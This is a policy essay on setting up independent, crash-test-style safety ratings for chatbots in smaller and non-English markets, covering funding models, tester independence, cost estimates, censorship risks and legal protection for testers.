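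A fixed AI test would go out of date much faster, because developers could train on the prompts as soon as parliament published them. Lawmakers should therefore put only the kinds of harm, the limit and the right to appeal in the law. An independent body could write the prompts, keep them secret and replace them every year. The limit could expire after two years unless the regulator reviews it, so companies can't rely on an old pass as the Indian carmakers did in Assam.

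### Protecting local companies, or local people

A country can also use safety rules to keep out foreign products. It could insist on tests at one state laboratory with a long queue, or show sample prompts to local developers first. Differences between national rules are expensive even when they aren't meant to keep products out. Wallbank and colleagues want Latin American countries to introduce the same rules together, because makers supply the whole region and a delay in one country can hold up the others.

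A language test isn't a trade barrier just because it is harder for some foreign companies. Such tests don't always favour regional models, since one of them, Sailor2, did worst in the Indonesian test. The regulator should apply the same prompts and limit to everyone, including the government's own chatbots, and accept results from any qualified tester, at home or abroad. If foreign products keep failing while local ones with similar answers pass, the regulator is protecting local companies.

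The most serious risk is that a government uses "local harms" to control what models may say. China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for chatbots in 2024. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The format is much like the legal test described above, but the first group of risks the requirements list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to undermine the state.

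The same document limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, including some about Chinese history and politics. A cap on refusals doesn't by itself protect free discussion, since a model can answer every question with the official view.

Censors can also use tests written by researchers with no political aims. The Indonesian test covers separatism and religious insults, and Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. A government could turn either set of prompts into a legal test and call it a safety rule.

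The legal minimum should therefore cover only harms to identifiable people, such as fraud, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The regulator should publish the full list of topics, and courts should be able to remove topics from it. Independent testers can still examine how chatbots handle religion or the monarchy and publish what they find, as long as no company needs a good score on those topics to sell its chatbot.

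## Paying for the tests and keeping the tester independent

Testing chatbots on fraud will eventually annoy a company, and testing them on religion or the monarchy may annoy a government. Either can end the testing if the tester depends on its money. Crash-testing programmes have faced this problem for decades and have found different ways to fund their work.

### Four ways to run a programme

The United States has the simplest arrangement. NHTSA, a government agency, runs the programme with public money, picks the cars and publishes the results. CarPro's *NHTSA Will Crash Test 37 Model Year 2025 Vehicles* (2024) reports that the new tests and older results that still applied would together cover about 87% of new vehicles. Carmakers can't keep a popular model out by refusing to pay, but they can lobby the government, and in 2025 they won a year's delay for the new rating tests.

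Euro NCAP's members and carmakers share the cost of testing, and whoever nominates a car pays for the tests, the assessment and the publication. To limit carmakers' influence over the testing, Euro NCAP has the final say on the laboratory, and no make may use the same one more than three times in a row. If a model is still unrated six months after the first cars reach the road, a member can take over and pay for the test.

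If a test reveals an unexpected problem soon after a car goes on sale, the carmaker can pay for a retest, and Euro NCAP publishes only the new result. In return, the carmaker has to find the cause, change its production and recall or otherwise update the cars already sold. Drivers probably benefit more from these fixes than they would from reading about the fault.

Global NCAP is a charity. According to its *Financial Statements 31 December 2024* (2024), its major donors are Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation, whose five-year grants were both due to end in 2025. Its first crash tests of Indian cars took place in Germany, so neither the tester nor the laboratory depended on India's car industry. It also accepts cars that makers volunteer. Latin NCAP, one of its projects, can audit any voluntary test at any time and did so twice in 2024.

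ASEAN NCAP grew around a road-safety institute that Malaysia's transport ministry has had since 2007. Abu Kassim, Mustaffa and colleagues, most of whom work for the programme, describe its set-up in *The New Car Assessment Program for Southeast Asian Countries* (2022). The Malaysian government helped pay for the institute's crash laboratory, the first in the region. Global NCAP funded the first round of tests and other foundations contributed later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Car Assessment Program for Southeast Asian Countries*. Motoring clubs from five countries sit on the steering committee, and engineers from Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Malaysian universities advise on the tests. In ten years the programme tested cars that cover almost 90% of the region's passenger-car sales.

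The last column of this table is partly an inference from who controls each programme:

| Programme | Who pays | Who picks the cars | Who could hold back a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency, or the government above it |
| Euro NCAP | Members and carmakers | Members, carmakers and third parties | Euro NCAP, for example while it investigates failed equipment |
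| Global NCAP | Mainly two foundations | The charity, and makers that volunteer | The charity's trustees |
| ASEAN NCAP | Malaysia, foundations and other donors | The programme, and makers that volunteer | The programme, or the Malaysian ministry |

An AI tester in a smaller market could learn the most from ASEAN NCAP, because a single institute with a laboratory and staff can start work before ten governments reach an agreement. But the host country can end up with too much influence. Indonesia has by far the largest population in the region, yet the steering committee includes no Indonesian motoring club.

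### The claim about airbag makers

In December 2022, after Global NCAP had given several Maruti Suzuki models one star, the company's chairman, R.C. Bhargava, said that component manufacturers such as airbag makers largely funded the programme. If that were true, the companies paying for the tests would profit when the programme called for more airbags.

Global NCAP calls the claim false and says component makers have never funded its crash tests. It had already faced talk of a commercial agenda in 2016, when David Ward named Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation as its two main funders. The 2024 report lists the same two, and an outside auditor examines the charity's accounts. This evidence is much better than Bhargava's remark, although the account of the dispute comes from Global NCAP.

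The denial covers only the crash tests. Global NCAP also campaigns for technologies such as anti-lock brakes for motorcycles, and in 2024 it held a workshop on speed assistance that technology suppliers attended. Their attendance doesn't show that they gave it money, but a tester can prevent such suspicions by publishing how much each named donor gave to each project. Maruti kept dealing with the programme, and in 2024 its new Dzire earned five stars in a voluntary test.

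### What one rating costs

India's road transport minister said in September 2026 that testing a car model costs about 6 million rupees under Bharat NCAP and about 25 million under international programmes (Nakhwa, Murali and Chaturvedi, *Bharat NCAP 2 to Expand Safety Assessment From October 2027*, 2026). At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is roughly $67,000 and $280,000. The minister was promoting his own programme, and the two prices may not cover the same tests.

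Australian ratings cost more. According to Gover's *European crash testing pays off for ANCAP*, the 34 ratings that ANCAP published in 2021–22 cost A$25.13 million, or about A$739,000 each. (The article gives an average of A$785,000, which doesn't match its own totals.) The destroyed cars alone were worth A$9.7 million. Equipment is also expensive. WardsAuto reports that one advanced female dummy has a list price of more than €1.3 million.

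ANCAP paid less than 5% of the total cost of testing, while Euro NCAP spent A$18.5 million and carmakers A$5.5 million. Cooperation with Euro NCAP accounted for 24 of the 34 models. Gover criticises ANCAP for taking credit for European work, but the arrangement is a bargain for a small market as long as the cars sold there are the same as those tested in Europe.

AI tests don't require cars or crash dummies, but large ones can still be expensive. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* cites HELM, a Stanford project that compared 30 models on 42 kinds of task. HELM spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time on open ones. The project is several years old, so these figures don't reflect current costs.

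A consumer rating needs far fewer prompts. The estimate below assumes 500 risky and 200 harmless prompts in each language, one answer to each prompt, and $15 an hour for labour. It uses the earlier figures of 15 minutes to write and check a prompt and three hours to send 150 prompts through an app.

| Item | Amount | Cost | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers who write or translate prompts | 175 hours | $2,625 | Each language |
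| Staff who collect the answers | 14 hours | $210 | Each product and language |
| Annotators: two people read 300 answers | 30 hours | $450 | Each product and language |
| Model access: a judge grades 700 answers | 1.4 million tokens | $21 | Each product and language |
| Computing, if the tester runs an open-weight model | 5 hours | $440 | Each such model |

The computing cost is based on the highest price Dias gives for renting processors from Google, $64,000 a month, or about $88 an hour. The judge's cost is based on a price of $15 per million tokens.

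Testing ten hosted products in six languages would then cost

6 × $2,625 + 60 × $681 ≈ $57,000

which is less than one rating under Bharat NCAP. But the tester has to repeat the work. The schedule suggested earlier comes to two full tests a year, with new prompts each time, and short tests in the other ten months. If each short test costs about $111 per product and language, the year's total comes to about $180,000. More than a third of that pays for the short tests, so a funder who pays only for a launch will leave the tester with ratings that soon go out of date.

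### Which costs countries can share

Countries can share the software, the scoring rules, the statistical methods and the security for hidden prompts. The UK AI Security Institute offers a free testing tool called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers one called Project Moonshot. One team can also run an open-weight model for all the countries.

Testers have to repeat some of their work for each language. Dias describes how researchers adapted an American bias test for India. Before the first experiment, they had to remove or rewrite questions, have people check that the rest made sense locally, machine-translate the questions into seven languages and have translators correct the results. A tester also has to recheck the model it uses as a judge in each language, and it needs accounts, phone numbers and legal advice in each country.

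In the estimate for ten products, paying native speakers to write prompts and read answers accounts for about three-quarters of the cost of a full test. Sharing therefore saves an AI tester less than it saves ANCAP, which can reuse whole crash tests. Sharing helps most between countries with a common language. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could share most of their Swahili prompts, changing the names of banks, laws and helplines to local ones.

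### What local testers lack

Dias wrote the brief for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. The brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners who test or audit AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The interviews show what obstacles these practitioners face, though 20 interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle is.

Many of the interviewees named computing power as a major obstacle. About three-quarters of the world's large processor clusters are in the United States, and most universities and charities cannot afford to rent the best chips by the month. This seems to conflict with the small computing bill above, but the two probably reflect different kinds of testing. Running very large open-weight models through huge sets of questions needs a lot of hardware, while sending 700 prompts to a bank's app needs almost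 none, so a tester short of chips should start with apps.

Skills are harder to rent, because training is expensive and trained people often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Testing also needs lawyers, social scientists and experts in subjects such as medicine, and interviewees said public research funds often undervalue law and the social sciences. Public money is scarce in general. Dias puts the initial government allocations at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the British institute in 2025.

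The legal obstacles mainly affect work with personal data. In Kenya, the research organisation AICE Africa had to use two expensive techniques, one that leaves data on local devices and one based on blockchain encryption, to comply with data laws there and in neighbouring countries. Dias thinks that removing names would have protected people just as well for a fraction of the price. American law also stops companies from giving personal messages to foreign authorities without a suitable agreement. A tester can avoid most of these obstacles by writing its own prompts, but not if it wants to sample real conversations or link ratings to fraud records.

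Few companies in these markets pay for testing voluntarily. One interviewee said that the companies that pay mostly have international clients and are responding to foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Some governments also fear that strict rules would provoke trade threats from the countries where the big developers are based.

Dias recommends that each country decide what to test through a national risk assessment, choose suitable methods, build skills and computing capacity, set criteria, and work with other countries. Where money is short, Dias would start with critical uses such as health, education and finance, along with checks on how organisations manage AI. Those management checks cost little, but a bank with an excellent risk policy can still have a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in Sundanese. A consumer tester should therefore test the chatbot's answers before checking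 how the bank manages AI.

### Who could do the job now

The Youth AI Safety Institute is the best-funded candidate. Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* gives its starting budget as $20 million a year, more than a hundred times the estimate above for testing ten products in six languages. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers. It will therefore rate products whose makers, or organisations tied to them, help fund it.

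Common Sense Media says that the institute alone controls its standards and research and has complete editorial independence. Its advisers can't be current employees or affiliates of funders or partner organisations, but they can be former ones, and the board includes a former head of AI at Apple. These rules are sensible, and Common Sense Media had already published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude. But the launch announcement doesn't give the amount each funder contributes, so readers can't tell from it how much funding the institute would lose if one left after a poor rating. The institute's work also concerns children, so a tester in Jakarta would gain more from its methods than from its ratings.

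The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is closer to smaller markets. Research groups from India, Brazil and elsewhere launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, advice on public purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI tools for doctors and other health workers.

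Its members know things that a laboratory abroad would miss. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot might miss an emergency. The five projects would produce methods and evidence, but not regular ratings of named products. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a founding partner, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and should avoid competing.

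Government institutes already have an international network, which helped produce the joint test in ten languages. They have skilled staff and can share methods. However, customers can't use that test to choose a product, because its published averages were anonymous. According to Dias, Kenya was the only developing country in the network. A government institute may also hesitate to embarrass a company from an allied country.

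### Auditors who look inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine leading AI companies as whole organisations, with access to confidential information. Unlike a consumer rating, the audit would go beyond testing a product to cover how the company trains its models, protects them from theft, uses unreleased models internally and makes safety decisions. Auditors would also read records and interview staff.

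The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

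Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors that apply to any tester. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait for a period before moving between an AI company and an audit job, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. The researchers also want new ways to pay auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

A full audit of this kind doesn't suit a developer with 20 employees. Brundage and colleagues designed it for companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best in the world, and most companies that adapt models in smaller markets are not among them. A small developer may have no unreleased models or safety committee for an auditor to examine. An audit of Google also wouldn't show how an Indonesian company later changed Gemma's safeguards.

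A small developer could still manage a one-day check of its records. The tester would ask which base model the developer used, what data it added, what it tested before release, who can change the filters and what happened to the last ten complaints. The answers would help explain a bad rating, and the check could reveal a problem the tester had not found by prompting the model, such as an unprotected file of customers' conversations.

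### A small tester for one region

The following plan is based on the evidence, but no existing body works exactly this way. It would suit a mid-sized country, or several countries sharing the work. The salaries and other costs are assumptions that local organisers would have to replace with local figures.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six full-time staff at $40,000 each | $240,000 |
| Tests of ten products in six languages | $180,000 |
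| Legal advice and insurance | $80,000 |
| Office, travel and publicity | $60,000 |
| Reserve | $40,000 |
| Total | $600,000 |

The staff would be a director, two engineers, a researcher for scoring and statistics, a coordinator for the native speakers, and someone to deal with journalists and complaints. Tests would take up 30% of the budget, which is close to the third of its own spending that ANCAP used for testing.

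A university could provide the office and the computers, and a consumer organisation could bring public trust and access to newspapers. Helplines and fraud investigators would help define harmful answers. Every country whose main language the tester rates should have a seat on the steering committee. ASEAN NCAP found that many people in its region had to translate results published in English, so the ratings should appear in the tested languages from the start.

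The first round could cover ten popular products in three languages, with prompts about fraud, medical advice and suicidal crises. It would cost about $28,000 by the estimate above. If a product is adapted from another model, the tester should also test the original.

These rules on money would limit anyone's influence:

- No donor provides more than a quarter of the income, and grants end in different years. Global NCAP's two main grants expired together, which a smaller body might not survive.
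- Companies whose products the tester rates can't make donations. They can pay a fixed fee for an earlier test, but can't cancel it once it has begun, and all such fees together stay below a fifth of the income.
- The tester publishes every payment on its website within a month.

If a donor that provided a quarter of its funding left, the tester would lose $150,000 and have to drop some languages, but it could keep operating. In a country with few foundations, these limits may be too strict at first, and a government grant may be the only realistic way to start. The grant should run for several years and give the ministry no vote on results.

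The steering committee would approve the methods and the budget but never see a rating before the public does. The head of testing would publish each result within 60 days of collecting the last answer, whoever paid for the test. Only a mistake in the test or a weakness that criminals could exploit at once would justify a delay, and a delay for such a weakness could last no more than 30 days.

Before publication, each company would receive its scores, the version details and a sample of the answers that counted against it, and would have 14 days to respond. The tester would correct any factual errors the company found. If the company disagreed with a judgement, two native speakers who hadn't seen the answer before would decide. The company's reply would appear next to the rating. A company that fixed the problem could pay for a retest, but both results would stay public with their dates,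 because customers had used the earlier version.

A lawsuit could still ruin a tester this small, even if the tester won. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith testers who follow accepted practice from legal action. Until they do, the tester should ask each company in writing for permission to test, and have a local lawyer check the rules on defamation, contracts and computer access. It should save every answer and write "61 of 500 answers were unsafe" rather than "this company endangers its customers". It could also register in the member country whose courts best protect such work, though staff and reviewers elsewhere would remain exposed. Before the first test, the partners should agree which of them will publish the results if a court stops the others.
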